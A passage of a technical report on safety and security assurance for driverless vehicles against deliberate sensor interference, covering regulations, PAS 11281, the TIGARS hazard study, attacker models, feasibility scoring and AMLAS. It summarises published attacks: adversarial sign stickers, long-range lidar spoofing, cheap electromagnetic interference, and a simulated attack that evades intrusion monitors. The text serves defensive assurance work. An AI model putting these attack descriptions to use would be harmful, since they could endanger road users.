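| Instrument | Is a safety case compulsory? | Where does deliberate interference go? | Does the text reach an attack through the sensors? | Who reads the case? |
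|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, third edition | No | Into the safety case, with a Security Plan for conventional security | Yes, as misleading sensor data | An assessor |
| PAS 1881, 2022 edition | No | Companion specifications give the security detail | Depends on the hazards the operator lists | Whoever the operator must convince |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | No | Guidance covers cybersecurity where it overlaps with safety | Arguably, as one of those overlaps | Whoever the developer must convince |
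| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes, as "safety argumentation" | Tampering and misuse into the safety analysis; cyber threats to Regulation No. 155 | Arguably, as wrong comprehension of the surroundings | Approval authority or its technical service |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | Yes, once in force or written into national law | Manufacturers must include cybersecurity capabilities; proposed guidance aligns reporting with Regulation No. 155 | Arguably, as a reasonably foreseeable condition | Approval authority or designated assessor |
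| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and draft principles | Through type approval, once the UN regulation applies | Outside the draft principles | The principle on hazards names no cause, so it could | Approval authority; the Secretary of State decides on authorisation |

### Wording that narrows the gap

No clause in the EU rules mentions deceiving a sensor, but several cover related acts. The hazard analysis must cover "intentional tampering" with the driving system. The European Commission defines that system as hardware and software, so the phrase fits covering a lidar better than altering a road sign. The analysis must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse by other road users. This could include a pedestrian wearing a jacket printed to defeat the detector, but it is hard to count someone aiming a laser from an upstairs window as a road user.

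The most useful wording concerns situations in which the vehicle creates unreasonable risk through "lack of or wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment". Detecting a phantom car or misreading a stop sign is a wrong comprehension of the environment. The Commission lists this as an example of an operational disturbance, which it illustrates elsewhere with fog, shadows and sunlight, so a manufacturer could argue that the clause is about natural causes. But neither the clause nor the manufacturer's overall statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk is limited to natural causes.

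The rules also require effective communication between the manufacturer's safety and cybersecurity departments. This addresses the cause of the gap, but a manufacturer can comply by holding regular meetings that never cover laser attacks. With little extra work, a developer could also list the known sensor attacks and note which file analyses each one. Both departments and the inspector could then see which attacks have no recorded analysis.

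An inspector who finds such a gap can ask for a test. The EU rules already require testers to simulate the failure of a single unit by feeding signals into the system. Testers could feed in a false lidar object with much the same equipment. This would show how the vehicle responds when a deception succeeds, but not how hard the deception is to achieve with a real laser.

Two more voluntary documents relate to the gap. BSI's PAS 11281 deals specifically with how security affects safety, and ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, is relevant to the robustness of the perception model. A manufacturer can use them, along with UL 4600, to add detail to a legally required safety case, but an approval authority can't insist on them unless the law refers to them.

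The UN texts may still change. A second phase of work runs from 2026 to 2028, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper from September 2026 that found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching provision for assessing them. Fixing those mismatches would be a good opportunity to specify which approval covers deliberate interference with sensors. In October the Netherlands proposed an AI management system alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover how manufacturers develop and verify their models, including perception models, so it could make someone responsible for the stop-sign problem. But it could also add a third department that the safety and security teams assume is handling the problem.

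## Joining safety and security in one argument

Security-informed safety brings malicious causes into the safety case itself, so that a deceived sensor does not fall between the safety and security teams.

### Adding malice to an existing safety case

In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) start from a developer's existing safety case. They argue that attackers change how likely each hazard is to lead to an accident, but not the hazards themselves. The developer adds an altered stop sign to the safety case as a new cause of a hazard already listed there.

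In this method, the reviewer goes through the claims one at a time and asks how security affects each. The reviewer then looks for security controls that could support the weakened claims and works out how those controls affect the design. The process is then repeated, since a new control can cause problems of its own.

They try this on an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. The top claim is that the device delivers its service. Safety engineers often leave the device's environment implicit in such a claim, but to cover security they have to describe the attackers, their resources and any outside protection. The claim that the device will stay safe in future has to allow for attackers becoming more capable, which may shorten the equipment's working life. Even the claim that the developer has dealt with the device's vulnerabilities is less certain,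 because someone could have tampered with a testing tool so that it doesn't report the vulnerabilities it finds.

For perception, the description of the environment probably matters most. A developer who describes only fog, glare and rain has implicitly assumed that nobody will tamper with a sign.

### PAS 11281 and the four things security can change

Bloomfield and Stroud later helped write PAS 11281, the British code of practice on how security affects vehicle safety. The first edition, BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), centrally recommends that a developer's safety case should take security threats into account. It is guidance, so developers can depart from it, but those who claim to comply must be able to justify any departure.

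A BSI annex lists, in general terms, four things that security concerns can change in a hazard analysis. The stop sign example shows what they mean in practice.

The system boundary may have to widen. Safety engineers can usually treat a road sign as a fixed part of the environment. If someone may alter the sign, the engineers have to trace the attack from the person who puts stickers on it, through the weakness in the perception model, to the vehicle's failure to stop. They can also take credit for protection outside the vehicle, such as a road crew that cleans signs.

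More systems may turn out to affect safety. BSI mentions entertainment systems, which have no direct safety role but can give an intruder a foothold. In the stop-sign case, a map that the developer bought for route planning becomes a safeguard if it records where the stop signs are.

There may be more stakeholders. The developer needs to talk to the road authority because it owns the sign and decides how quickly to repair it.

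Some design assumptions may no longer be valid, above all the assumption that redundant parts fail independently. BSI also recommends that developers work out how much their conclusion that a risk is tolerable depends on their assumptions about attackers' numbers, abilities and motives.

The 2018 edition is mostly about networks, software and access control. It mentions cameras that read road signs only as an example of an innovation that can undermine earlier assumptions, and sensor spoofing only in a government principle reproduced in an annex. The second edition, BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026), published on 7 April, goes further. Its scope statement counts a computer vision system reading a road sign as digital communication between the vehicle and the outside world. An altered sign is then something like a forged message, which the code covers. A laser aimed at a lidar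 is harder to include, because ordinary reflections carry no message to forge.

If a sign is a message, it falls under a 2018 BSI recommendation against basing safety-related decisions on external information unless the source is trustworthy, the vehicle can verify the information, or ignoring it would be unacceptably risky. A vehicle should therefore obey a stop sign that it can't verify, because the sign may be genuine, but it shouldn't speed up in response to an unverified speed-limit sign.

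The code may also help with the problem of two approvals. Stroud, in *PAS 11281*, quotes a proposed interpretation document for UN Regulation No. 155, the cybersecurity regulation. The document would let manufacturers justify their design decisions using PAS 11281 and other standards on claims, arguments and evidence. A manufacturer could then use much the same argument in its security file and its safety file.

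### A risk assessment in seven steps

The 2018 edition of PAS 11281 recommends a detailed risk assessment but leaves the method open. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) set out a seven-step process to go with it in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a set of notes from TIGARS, a British and Japanese research project.

1. Describe the system, its surroundings and its assets, and agree what decision the assessment will support.
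2. Collect existing analyses, define the threats of concern and the criteria for risk, and model the system in enough detail to study those threats.
3. Look for conflicts between safety requirements and security policies, resolve them, and record the trade-offs.
4. Go through the architecture and identify hazards, their consequences, the vulnerabilities and causes behind them, and the protection that already exists.
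5. Turn the results into specific attack scenarios, concentrating on those with large consequences.
6. Rank the scenarios by the capability an attacker would need and the harm that would follow.
7. Review the remaining options and uncertainties, ask whether the assumed threats were appropriate, and add controls where necessary.

When the team narrows down its list, it concentrates on scenarios with large consequences, which is a drawback for perception interference. A needless stop usually causes little harm, so the team could drop that scenario early, even though repeated stops could add up to more harm than a severe attack that nobody carries out.

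### The TIGARS hazard study

The TIGARS team applied the fourth step, the preliminary risk analysis, to its research vehicle. The vehicle, a modified Yamaha golf cart intended as a taxi on private property, detected obstacles and adjusted its speed to the traffic ahead.

The TIGARS team used a hazard and operability study, or Hazop, in which engineers apply a standard list of guidewords to each flow of data between two components. Each guideword describes a way in which the data could go wrong. For each deviation, the engineers record the possible causes, the resulting hazard and the existing protection. The team added malicious acts to the faults and accidents that a conventional study lists as causes. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend including security specialists as well as safety engineers, because judging whether an attack would succeed takes both kinds of knowledge.

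The team examined three data flows, all at interfaces with machine-learning components such as object detection and sensor fusion. It assumed an attacker with sophisticated skills and expert knowledge of the vehicle, because anyone can buy the vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it. This reasoning is a little weaker for a robotaxi that the operator never sells, though an attacker may still be able to buy the same model of lidar.

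The published extract covers the camera under the guideword "no action", meaning that no image arrives. The team listed two causes, a hardware failure and tampering with the lens, and both lead to the same hazard, "spurious safety stopping". The cart already had some protection, because it compared the camera's results with the lidar's and operators checked it before tests. The team recommended also checking that the camera feed is live and that the image quality is good enough.

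A needless stop counts as a hazard because the cart makes an emergency stop whenever its adaptive cruise control fails. A person who covers the lens can therefore use this safety measure to force a needless stop. Bloomfield and colleagues add that someone who feeds false data to the planner could trigger the emergency brake at a chosen moment, such as when the vehicle is in the middle of a junction.

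Other tests on the same cart, with no attacker involved, suggest that this might not take much. A single brake instruction forced the cart to a complete stop before it could accelerate again, and the software sometimes sent one when the object ahead was at a safe distance. The team proposed that the cart should react only to several brake signals in a row. That would filter out a stray error, but not an attacker who can keep up the deception for that many signals, and it would delay braking when the obstacle is real. For example, a vehicle that receives ten signals a second and waits for three starts braking 0.2 seconds later, and at 50 km/h it travels another 2.8 metres in that time.

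The two camera checks would catch a covered lens or a blurred picture, but not an altered stop sign, because a working camera produces a sharp image of it. To find that case, the team would have to apply a guideword for a wrong value to the output of object detection, where a stop sign has been labelled as a speed limit sign. The cart was also a research vehicle not built to an automotive standard, so the study is better evidence that the method finds problems than that production vehicles have these particular problems.

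### Ways to arrange the argument

A developer can write one merged case for the claim that the vehicle is safe and secure. Bloomfield and colleagues (2013) divide such a claim into issues that concern only security, only safety, or both. Theft of customer data would concern only security and worn brake pads only safety, while the altered sign concerns both. With a merged case, nobody can leave the shared issues to another document, and the same reviewers see what a security control achieves and any loss of safety it causes.

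The disadvantages of a combined case are its size and the need for secrecy. BSI notes that the documentation behind a safety case can run to thousands of pages even without security material. Safety engineers usually publicise hazards so that others can act on them, while security engineers tend to withhold vulnerabilities until they have a solution. If one document contains both, the developer either restricts all of it or maintains an edited copy.

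The alternative is a safety case that cites a separate security case, which ISO/SAE 21434 already requires manufacturers to write. *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (Mohamad, Åström and colleagues, 2020) examined what two large Swedish manufacturers, one of cars and one of trucks, needed from security cases, in a study with 28 participants. At the truck maker, 12 people proposed uses in a workshop, ten security experts ranked them, and the researchers interviewed five people with a stake in the leading ones, including a company lawyer. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) counts thirteen uses in all, spread over the whole life of a vehicle. Because a security case has so many readers outside the safety team, there is good reason to keep it separate. Security specialists can also then update it at their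 own pace and control who sees it.

The link between the two cases is the weak point, because the security case may support a different claim from the one the safety case needs. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (Mohamad, 2021) describes several methods, including Mohamad's own, that build the security argument around assets, meaning things of value to an organisation, project or system. A stop sign belongs to the road authority, so a manufacturer could protect every asset on its list without considering the sign. The manufacturer could list the correct output of the perception model as an asset, which would make tampering with the sign a relevant threat, but if nobody thinks to do this, the safety case will cite a security case that omits the sign.

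Somebody also has to maintain the link. In his later thesis, Mohamad reports that companies mostly handle security evidence team by team, with no framework for the whole organisation, and that their difficulties are more organisational than technical. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* released guidance in 2025 on aligning safety and security activities so that each informs the other. The group is still working on how to evaluate risks that involve both, which is the guidance a developer most needs when assessing a spoofed sensor.

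The claim-by-claim review from 2013 suggests another arrangement, in which security has no branch of its own. The developer keeps the existing safety case and records how an attacker could make each claim, assumption and piece of evidence false. Each entry is a defeater, which the developer has to answer with a design change, a security control or a narrower claim.

This approach suits perception interference well, because an altered sign causes harm by making an assumption false. But reviewers can challenge only what is written down, so they won't catch a hazard that the safety case omits. An attack that slightly weakens several claims may look harmless when each claim is reviewed separately. And an assessor who wants to know how the developer dealt with a particular laser attack may have to piece the answer together from a dozen places.

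A mixture is probably the most workable approach. The developer would review every safety claim for deliberate interference, keep an index of the claims each known attack affects, and cite the security case for conventional matters such as software updates. Even this is demanding. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, expect the industry to find PAS 11281 challenging, and observe that developers of autonomous vehicles don't generally address security-informed safety explicitly.

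### Conflicts between safety and security measures

No arrangement removes the conflicts between safety and security measures. BSI gives the example of an access system that stays locked when it fails, which keeps intruders out but also traps people inside during a fire. Another is a car that calls the emergency services after a crash. If it calls at the slightest sign of a crash, injured people are more likely to get help, but an attacker can more easily flood the services with false calls.

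Redundancy causes a similar difficulty, because a second type of sensor protects against the failure of the first but also gives an attacker something else to interfere with. In the overview to the TIGARS notes, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend weighing the benefits of diversity against the added complexity and the larger attack surface.

BSI's general position is that security must not dilute safety responsibilities, but it concedes that this leaves open the question "safe for whom?" A taxi that brakes hard whenever its sensors disagree may protect its passenger but endanger the motorcyclist behind it.

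### A worked argument for an altered stop sign

Suppose a developer runs driverless taxis in a city, and someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that the perception model classifies it as a speed-limit sign. The details and figures in this example are invented.

The top claim is that the risk of harm from a taxi failing to stop at a junction with an altered stop sign is acceptable.

The context limits the claim to taxis driving on mapped streets at up to 50 km/h. An altered sign is a genuine sign that someone has covered, painted or put stickers on. The attacker works from public property, has studied a similar vehicle, and has no access to the developer's computers. The developer's acceptance criterion is at most 1 failure to give way to crossing traffic per 100,000 approaches to altered signs. The developer considers this rate no worse than that of a careful human driver at ordinary junctions.

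The argument is that a taxi stops if either the map or the camera shows a stop sign, so an altered sign matters only where the map lacks it. Even then, the taxi gives way to any crossing traffic it detects. Five subclaims support this argument.

| Subclaim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The map contains nearly all the stop signs on the streets served | A fresh survey to compare with the map; records of how soon new signs are added |
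| The camera still recognises some altered signs | Track tests of the current software with physically altered signs, at several distances and in different light |
| A taxi that misses the sign usually gives way to crossing traffic | Tests with crossing cars, cyclists and pedestrians |
| Stopping for false stop signs does not create unacceptable risk | Braking tests with vehicles following; records of needless stops |
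| Nobody has tampered with the map | The security case for storing and delivering the map |

The argument needs the subclaim about false stop signs because the taxi stops if either the map or the camera indicates a stop sign. Anyone holding up a printed stop sign can therefore halt a taxi in the middle of a block. The developer could prevent this by requiring the map and the camera to agree, but then the taxi would not stop at a real stop sign that had been altered so the camera missed it, even if the map showed the sign.

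The developer assumes that gaps in the map are unrelated to which signs people alter, and that the stickers affect only how the vehicle reads the sign, not how it detects traffic.

Suppose the evidence shows that the map lacks 1 stop sign in 200 and that the camera misreads an altered sign on 60% of approaches. Crossing traffic is close enough to matter on 10% of approaches, and a taxi that has missed the sign fails to give way to that traffic 2% of the time. Multiplying these gives 0.005 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.6 failures per 100,000 approaches, which meets the criterion.

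The first defeater concerns the assumption about gaps in the map. A person can look for a stop sign that went up last week, put stickers on it, and watch whether the taxis stop. At that junction, the chance that the map lacks the sign is 1 instead of 1 in 200, and the failure rate rises to 120 per 100,000 approaches, even though the survey and test results are still correct. The developer could respond by keeping taxis off a street until the map includes its new signs, but it would need prompt notice from the road authority, whose records would then become part of the evidence.

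The second defeater is that the developer may have run the track tests with sticker patterns that other people had designed against other perception models. If so, the 60% figure is weak evidence of how often the camera would misread stickers designed by an attacker who has studied a similar vehicle. The developer could repeat the tests with patterns designed against its own model. It could also assume that the camera misreads every altered sign, which raises the original result from 0.6 to 1 per 100,000. That only just meets the criterion, but the developer no longer has to defend how well the camera resists stickers. It would then do better to work on the map and on giving way to crossing traffic.

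## Stating the attacker assumed and the threats left out

The figures in the argument about the altered stop sign depended on a brief description of the attacker. A claim that a vehicle resists interference means little unless the developer states whose interference it resists. The developer does this in an attacker model, a written set of assumptions about an attacker's aims, knowledge, equipment, access and persistence.

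### What the attacker model has to fix

The attacker's aim determines what counts as a successful attack. Making a vehicle stop gently for a phantom car fails if the aim is a crash, but succeeds if the aim is a traffic jam. Another possible aim is hijacking, which *Beyond Crash* (2026) examines. The attacker drives ahead of the victim with a large screen on the back of the car, watches how the victim responds, and adjusts the picture accordingly.

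Researchers grade an attacker's knowledge of the perception software as white-box (complete), grey-box (partial) or black-box (no access to the internals). Two-thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed in 2022 assumed white-box knowledge, and only 9.3% assumed black-box. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a vehicle, which weakens the case for dismissing white-box attacks as unrealistic. The attacker in *Beyond Crash* infers the likely design from the vehicle's make, model and public information. Attackers can also buy the same vehicle or sensor and practise on it, as the TIGARS team assumed. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), which covers vehicle electronics, includes an analyst with a spare unit from the parts market, a laboratory and no time limit.

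It is safer to assume that the attacker knows the design and to rely on something they cannot learn in advance. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) takes this approach with a lidar chip meant to resist spoofing. The assumed attacker may know how the defence works and can send laser pulses of any timing and strength, but cannot predict the random settings the lidar picks for each shot.

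The model also has to state the attacker's equipment, what it costs, how far it reaches and whether it needs a clear line of sight. These can change quickly. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists the greatest distance at which researchers had physically demonstrated lidar spoofing: 1 metre in 2015, 5 metres in 2017 and 15 metres in 2023. The paper's own roadside device aimed from 110 metres away at a car travelling at 60 km/h. It needed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height, so a winding street would still give some protection.

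A low success rate is less reassuring when the attacker can stay on site longer and make more attempts. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once if it is tried on 50 passing vehicles and the attempts are independent. The number of places attacked at once also matters, because a support team that can rescue one stranded vehicle may not be able to rescue a dozen.

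The claims in this table are invented. In each row, the developer changes one entry in the attacker model.

| Attack | Claim and attacker assumed | Entry changed | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign | The camera reads 95% of altered signs correctly when the attacker copies published sticker patterns | Access: the attacker buys the same vehicle and tries out patterns on it | The 95% no longer applies, and the developer needs tests with patterns designed against this camera |
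| Lidar spoofer | The vehicle detects a stopped car and starts braking before it comes within the spoofer's 15-metre range | Distance: the spoofer reaches 110 metres | The claim fails, because the attacker can hide the stopped car before braking has to start |
| Thrown object | If one person breaks one vehicle's lidar with a stone, the vehicle stops safely and staff recover it within 20 minutes | Places: a group attacks ten vehicles on the same evening | Each vehicle still stops safely, but the recovery time no longer holds |

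An attack is more likely to succeed if the attacker can choose and study the target. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of published attacks on commercial cars. Most attacks failed, but some succeeded every time against particular functions. An attacker who can try several cars will pick the vulnerable one, so the average success rate is a poor guide to the danger.

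### Reasons for leaving a threat out

No developer can analyse every possible attacker, so every safety case leaves some threats out, and UL 4600 requires an argument for each exclusion. Developers are likely to argue that the attack costs too much, that it is a matter for the police, that it would fool a human driver too, or that it lies outside the operational design domain (ODD).

The cost of an attack is easy to check but soon goes out of date. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used high-end laboratory equipment to find ways of disrupting a lidar with electromagnetic interference, then repeated the attacks with cheaper parts. A $168 set-up could remove points from one lidar's data or switch the lidar off, while adding false points took a set-up costing about $2,300. A developer who had priced the attack from the laboratory equipment would have overestimated what an attacker had to spend. Sato and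 colleagues call their device costly, but see no major technical obstacle to using it on public roads, and suggest that someone might do so to damage the reputation of driverless services. A developer who relies on cost should therefore state the price, the date and the kind of attacker that price would deter.

Causing a crash by deceiving a vehicle is presumably a crime almost everywhere, and a developer can reasonably expect the police to deal with criminals. But the scope statement of UL 4600 includes malicious physical acts, so a developer can't leave an act out of the safety case just because it is criminal. Policing reduces risk by deterring attackers and preventing repeat attacks, and both depend on someone noticing the attack. A thrown stone leaves damage and often witnesses, but the infrared laser that Sato and colleagues used is invisible to people, and its operator may be 110 metres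 away. The developer could claim some risk reduction from policing for stones, but to do so for lasers it would first have to explain how the police would learn of an attack.

The comparison with human drivers is a stronger argument. If someone bolts a convincing stop sign to a pole, careful drivers will stop for it, and it's hard to demand more of a robotaxi. The comparison fails when software and people perceive a scene differently. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies patterns that software mistakes for genuine signs but that look harmless to people. A developer can test the justification by showing people the scene from the driver's seat and counting how many make the vehicle's mistake. Even if most of them do, drivers vary, but the vehicles in a fleet may all run the same perception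 model, so a pattern that fools one vehicle will probably fool the rest.

A related argument is that the attack adds nothing to what people can already do. Breier and Hou consider an attack irrelevant if an easier one can cause at least the same damage and requires no more time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity or equipment. Anyone can stop a robotaxi on a quiet street by standing in front of it, so a laser that only stops it there adds nothing. But on a fast road, the same laser might make the vehicle brake hard in front of a lorry, which a bystander could hardly do without risking death. The argument also fails if the developer can prevent the easier attack, because the harder one may then be the easiest that remains.

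Excluding interference from the ODD is the weakest justification. Unlike snow, an attacker can seek out the places where the vehicle is most vulnerable. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a method that finds an effective place to attack from by scoring how vulnerable a vehicle's position estimate is to false lidar returns. In tests on ground vehicles, the attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane. A developer who averages the risk over the whole ODD will underestimate it at the place the attacker chooses.

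Sensors can detect some attacks, as they can detect snow. Sato and colleagues note that their object-removal attacks work like jamming and leave a distinctive random pattern of points, which should not be hard to detect. A developer could exclude that kind of jamming from the ODD and have the vehicle stop when the pattern appears, but an altered sign produces no similar signal to detect.

### What is foreseeable after publication

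UL 4600 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse", and whether an attack has been published should affect whether it counts. For engineering purposes, though perhaps not in court, a developer could call an attack foreseeable as soon as anyone publishes it. If that meant the vehicle had to withstand every published attack, few vehicles could be approved. The developer could instead wait to call an attack foreseeable until someone uses it on a public road, but then people would be harmed before the developer recognized the danger.

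It is more sensible for publication of an attack to create a duty to analyse it. Breier and Hou have a rule for hardware attacks that would transfer well. They count an attack as known if someone has published it against the same family of component in a comparable configuration. It counts towards the vehicle's exposure only if one of the attackers in the model has the access it required. If a published attack could do serious harm, the developer also needs stronger evidence, in the form of test results that the assessment team can review rather than a supplier's summary.

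A developer using one of the lidar models that Sato and colleagues tested should run its own spoofing tests. A developer using a different lidar could argue that the result doesn't apply, but it would have to identify the difference that protects its sensor.

Attacks on several sensors at once are a harder case because less has been published about them. Most of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed concern a single sensor. But Sato and colleagues see no technical difficulty in running several of their devices together to attack several lidars. A modest extension of a published attack should count as foreseeable, since attackers can read the same papers and think of the same next step.

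### Feasibility ratings and why they age

ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating how easily someone could carry out an attack. In the simplest, the rating depends only on the attacker's route, so an attack over a network is rated high and one that needs physical access is rated very low. A laser beam from across the road fits neither description. A developer who treats it as physical access will give it the lowest rating, no matter how easy the lidar is to spoof.

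The most detailed method adds up points for five factors, which Breier and Hou set out as follows. More points mean a harder attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
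| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

An attack's feasibility rating can rise without any change to the vehicle. In an invented example, a team rates a roadside lidar spoofer before anyone has built one. The team assumes the attack needs six months (17), an expert (6), public knowledge (0) and bespoke equipment (7), and that the window of opportunity is easy because the road is open to everyone (1). The total is 31, so feasibility is very low. A university then publishes a working design, which a proficient person (3) can copy in a month (4). The total drops to 15, and feasibility becomes medium. If someone later sells a kit that takes a week to assemble (1) and counts as specialised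 equipment (4), the total falls to 9 and feasibility becomes high.

Breier and Hou find the same effect in their own field. In their example, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a security check in a vehicle computer. The attack scores 27 for the first attacker and 11 for someone with a spare unit who follows the published procedure, so its feasibility rises from very low to high. They recommend rating attacks by how feasible they are for the second person, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, and developers should do the same for sensor attacks.

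Revisions to the standards may not solve the problem. According to Eaton's *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd Edition* (2025), a presentation from a vehicle-parts supplier, work on the new edition was running late and no change was planned to the standard's scope or structure. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, lists a draft companion document on "targeted attack feasibility", the rating a developer aims for after adding protection. A target of "low" can go out of date just as a rating can.

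### What AI changes in the ratings

AI systems can now do much of the work of a skilled software intruder, so a developer can no longer assume that expertise is scarce. Software can also replace inside knowledge. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulates an attacker who has already reached a car's internal network. The attacker records normal messages, fits a statistical model to them and uses it to send false but plausible reports of the car's position in its lane. The simulated car moved 1.25 metres sideways, enough to leave the lane, and none of the seven monitoring systems raised an alarm more than 2.4% of the time.

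This attack did about as well as one that used the car's design data but needed 13 fewer points, which raised its feasibility from low to high. The model is a conventional statistical one, not an AI agent, and the attack is an intrusion, so the result doesn't show that deceiving a sensor has become easier.

The evidence on sensor attacks mostly concerns work done at a desk. Ma and colleagues' attack uses AI models that generate images from text. Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could work out how a sensor error spreads through a vehicle's software, and considered the results promising for automation. Neither use of AI helps much with aiming a laser. The difficulties Sato and colleagues describe are physical. At 100 metres, a small flaw in the optics or a delay in a motor can make the beam miss by metres, and firing pulses faster overheats the laser.

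If AI lets a layman replace the expert in the first spoofer example, the total falls from 31 points to 25, and feasibility is still very low. If AI also cuts the work from six months to one, the total falls to 12 and feasibility is high. The developer therefore needs to know whether AI speeds up building and aiming the device, and there is little evidence on that yet. An altered sign is closer to software, because anyone can print the image once someone has designed it. Its rating will probably go out of date sooner.

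### Wording for an exclusion

Breier and Hou ask developers who leave out a hardware attack to record the reason, the assumption behind it and the events that would reopen the decision. An exclusion for perception interference should also state what the vehicle does if the assumption is false, because a vehicle may meet the attack before the developer hears of it. This statement must also cover the case where nobody notices the attack. The following invented wording is for a city robotaxi with lidar, cameras and radar.

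> The developer assumes that nobody will make one vehicle's lidar and cameras both report the same non-existent obstacle at the same time, but only on streets where the vehicle travels at up to 50 km/h. In December 2026, most published attacks target one sensor, and the combined attack by Khan and colleagues exists only in simulation. For someone who copies published work, the developer allows one month (4 points), an expert (6), public knowledge (0), a moderate window (4) and bespoke equipment (7), and the total of 21 means low feasibility. The developer does not count policing or the secrecy of its design as protection. The vehicle records every obstacle that the lidar and cameras report but the radar does not confirm, and an engineer reviews these records weekly. The developer reconsiders the assumption within 30 days if three unexplained cases occur on one street, if anyone demonstrates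 the combined attack on a real vehicle, or if the developer changes a sensor or the fusion software. When the radar does not confirm an obstacle, the vehicle slows gently where the distance allows, stops before reaching the obstacle and alerts remote support. After two such alerts from one street within an hour, the developer sends no more vehicles there until someone has inspected it. If the radar also reports the false obstacle, the vehicle brakes as it would for a real one. The developer has tested this braking with other vehicles following, and counts the expected injuries in the total risk.

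## Robustness claims in machine-learning assurance frameworks

The safety case has to describe both the attacker and how well the perception software copes with interference. That software learns from examples, so engineers cannot point to a line of code that recognises a stop sign. The argument therefore relies on claims about how the trained model behaves. A robustness claim is a claim that the model keeps working when its input varies.

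Lee, Zhu and colleagues warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. An engineer who is thinking only of rain and one who is thinking of sabotage can both write that a model is robust. The frameworks that guide developers in making such claims focus mostly on natural conditions such as rain.

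### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) method has six stages that together produce a safety case for one learned component (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). It is mainly for models trained on labelled examples before deployment.

In stage 1, the developer uses the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle to decide what the component must do. In one example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the vehicle is 50 metres from the crossing. The developer writes this requirement without mentioning neural networks or error rates, and can make it less demanding if another part of the vehicle provides a backup. If the hazard analysis includes a pedestrian in a jacket printed to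 defeat the detector, the developer adds that pedestrian to the component's safety case at this stage.

In stage 2, the developer sets requirements for the model, which must always cover both performance and robustness. The robustness claim has its own branch of the argument. Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as performing well on inputs that are similar to the training data but different from them, and give flooded roads and sensor failure as examples. Their sample requirements cover lighting conditions and a person's pose. A security requirement belongs here only if it affects how safety-critical the model's output is. A requirement about altered stop signs would qualify, so a developer may include one, but the definition of robustness doesn't require it.

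In Stage 3, which concerns data, the developer lists the ways the input can vary and checks that the data cover them. For a model that classifies road signs, Hawkins and colleagues combine 43 classes of sign with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of partial covering, which gives 16,856 combinations, none involving tampering. A developer could add "altered" as another category, but it would contain countless patterns, and an attacker needs only one that works.

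Engineers think more like attackers when they collect data for the final tests. They aim to test the model "to breaking point", look for realistic ways it may fail, and keep the data hidden from the people who train it. Attack images would fit well in these data, but images collected in advance can't adapt to the particular model as an attacker can.

In Stage 4, training, the developer compares candidate models and records the compromises, such as giving up some accuracy for robustness. The developer would need to justify a decision to train on attack examples at this stage.

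In stage 5, people independent of the developers verify the model by testing, mathematical proof or both. The tests must show that performance holds up in adverse conditions or when something disturbs the signal. An attacker could cause such a disturbance, but tests that used only blur and sensor noise would also satisfy the wording.

The first version of AMLAS names adversaries as a source of trouble only in stage 6, when the model is put into the vehicle. It lists "adversarial behaviours" among the causes of erroneous inputs, which the developer must record in a log. The surrounding system must then detect the erroneous behaviour and respond acceptably. AMLAS therefore treats an attack more as something for the vehicle to tolerate than as something for the model to resist. This is reasonable, since no known model resists every attack, but it lets a developer complete the robustness branch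 from stage 2 without testing any.

### SACE and the whole system

SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) is York's companion method for the complete system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an iterative, eight-stage method for systems that operate in complex but known domains. The developer derives the safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. As with AMLAS, each activity supplies material for a ready-made argument pattern (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, 2026).

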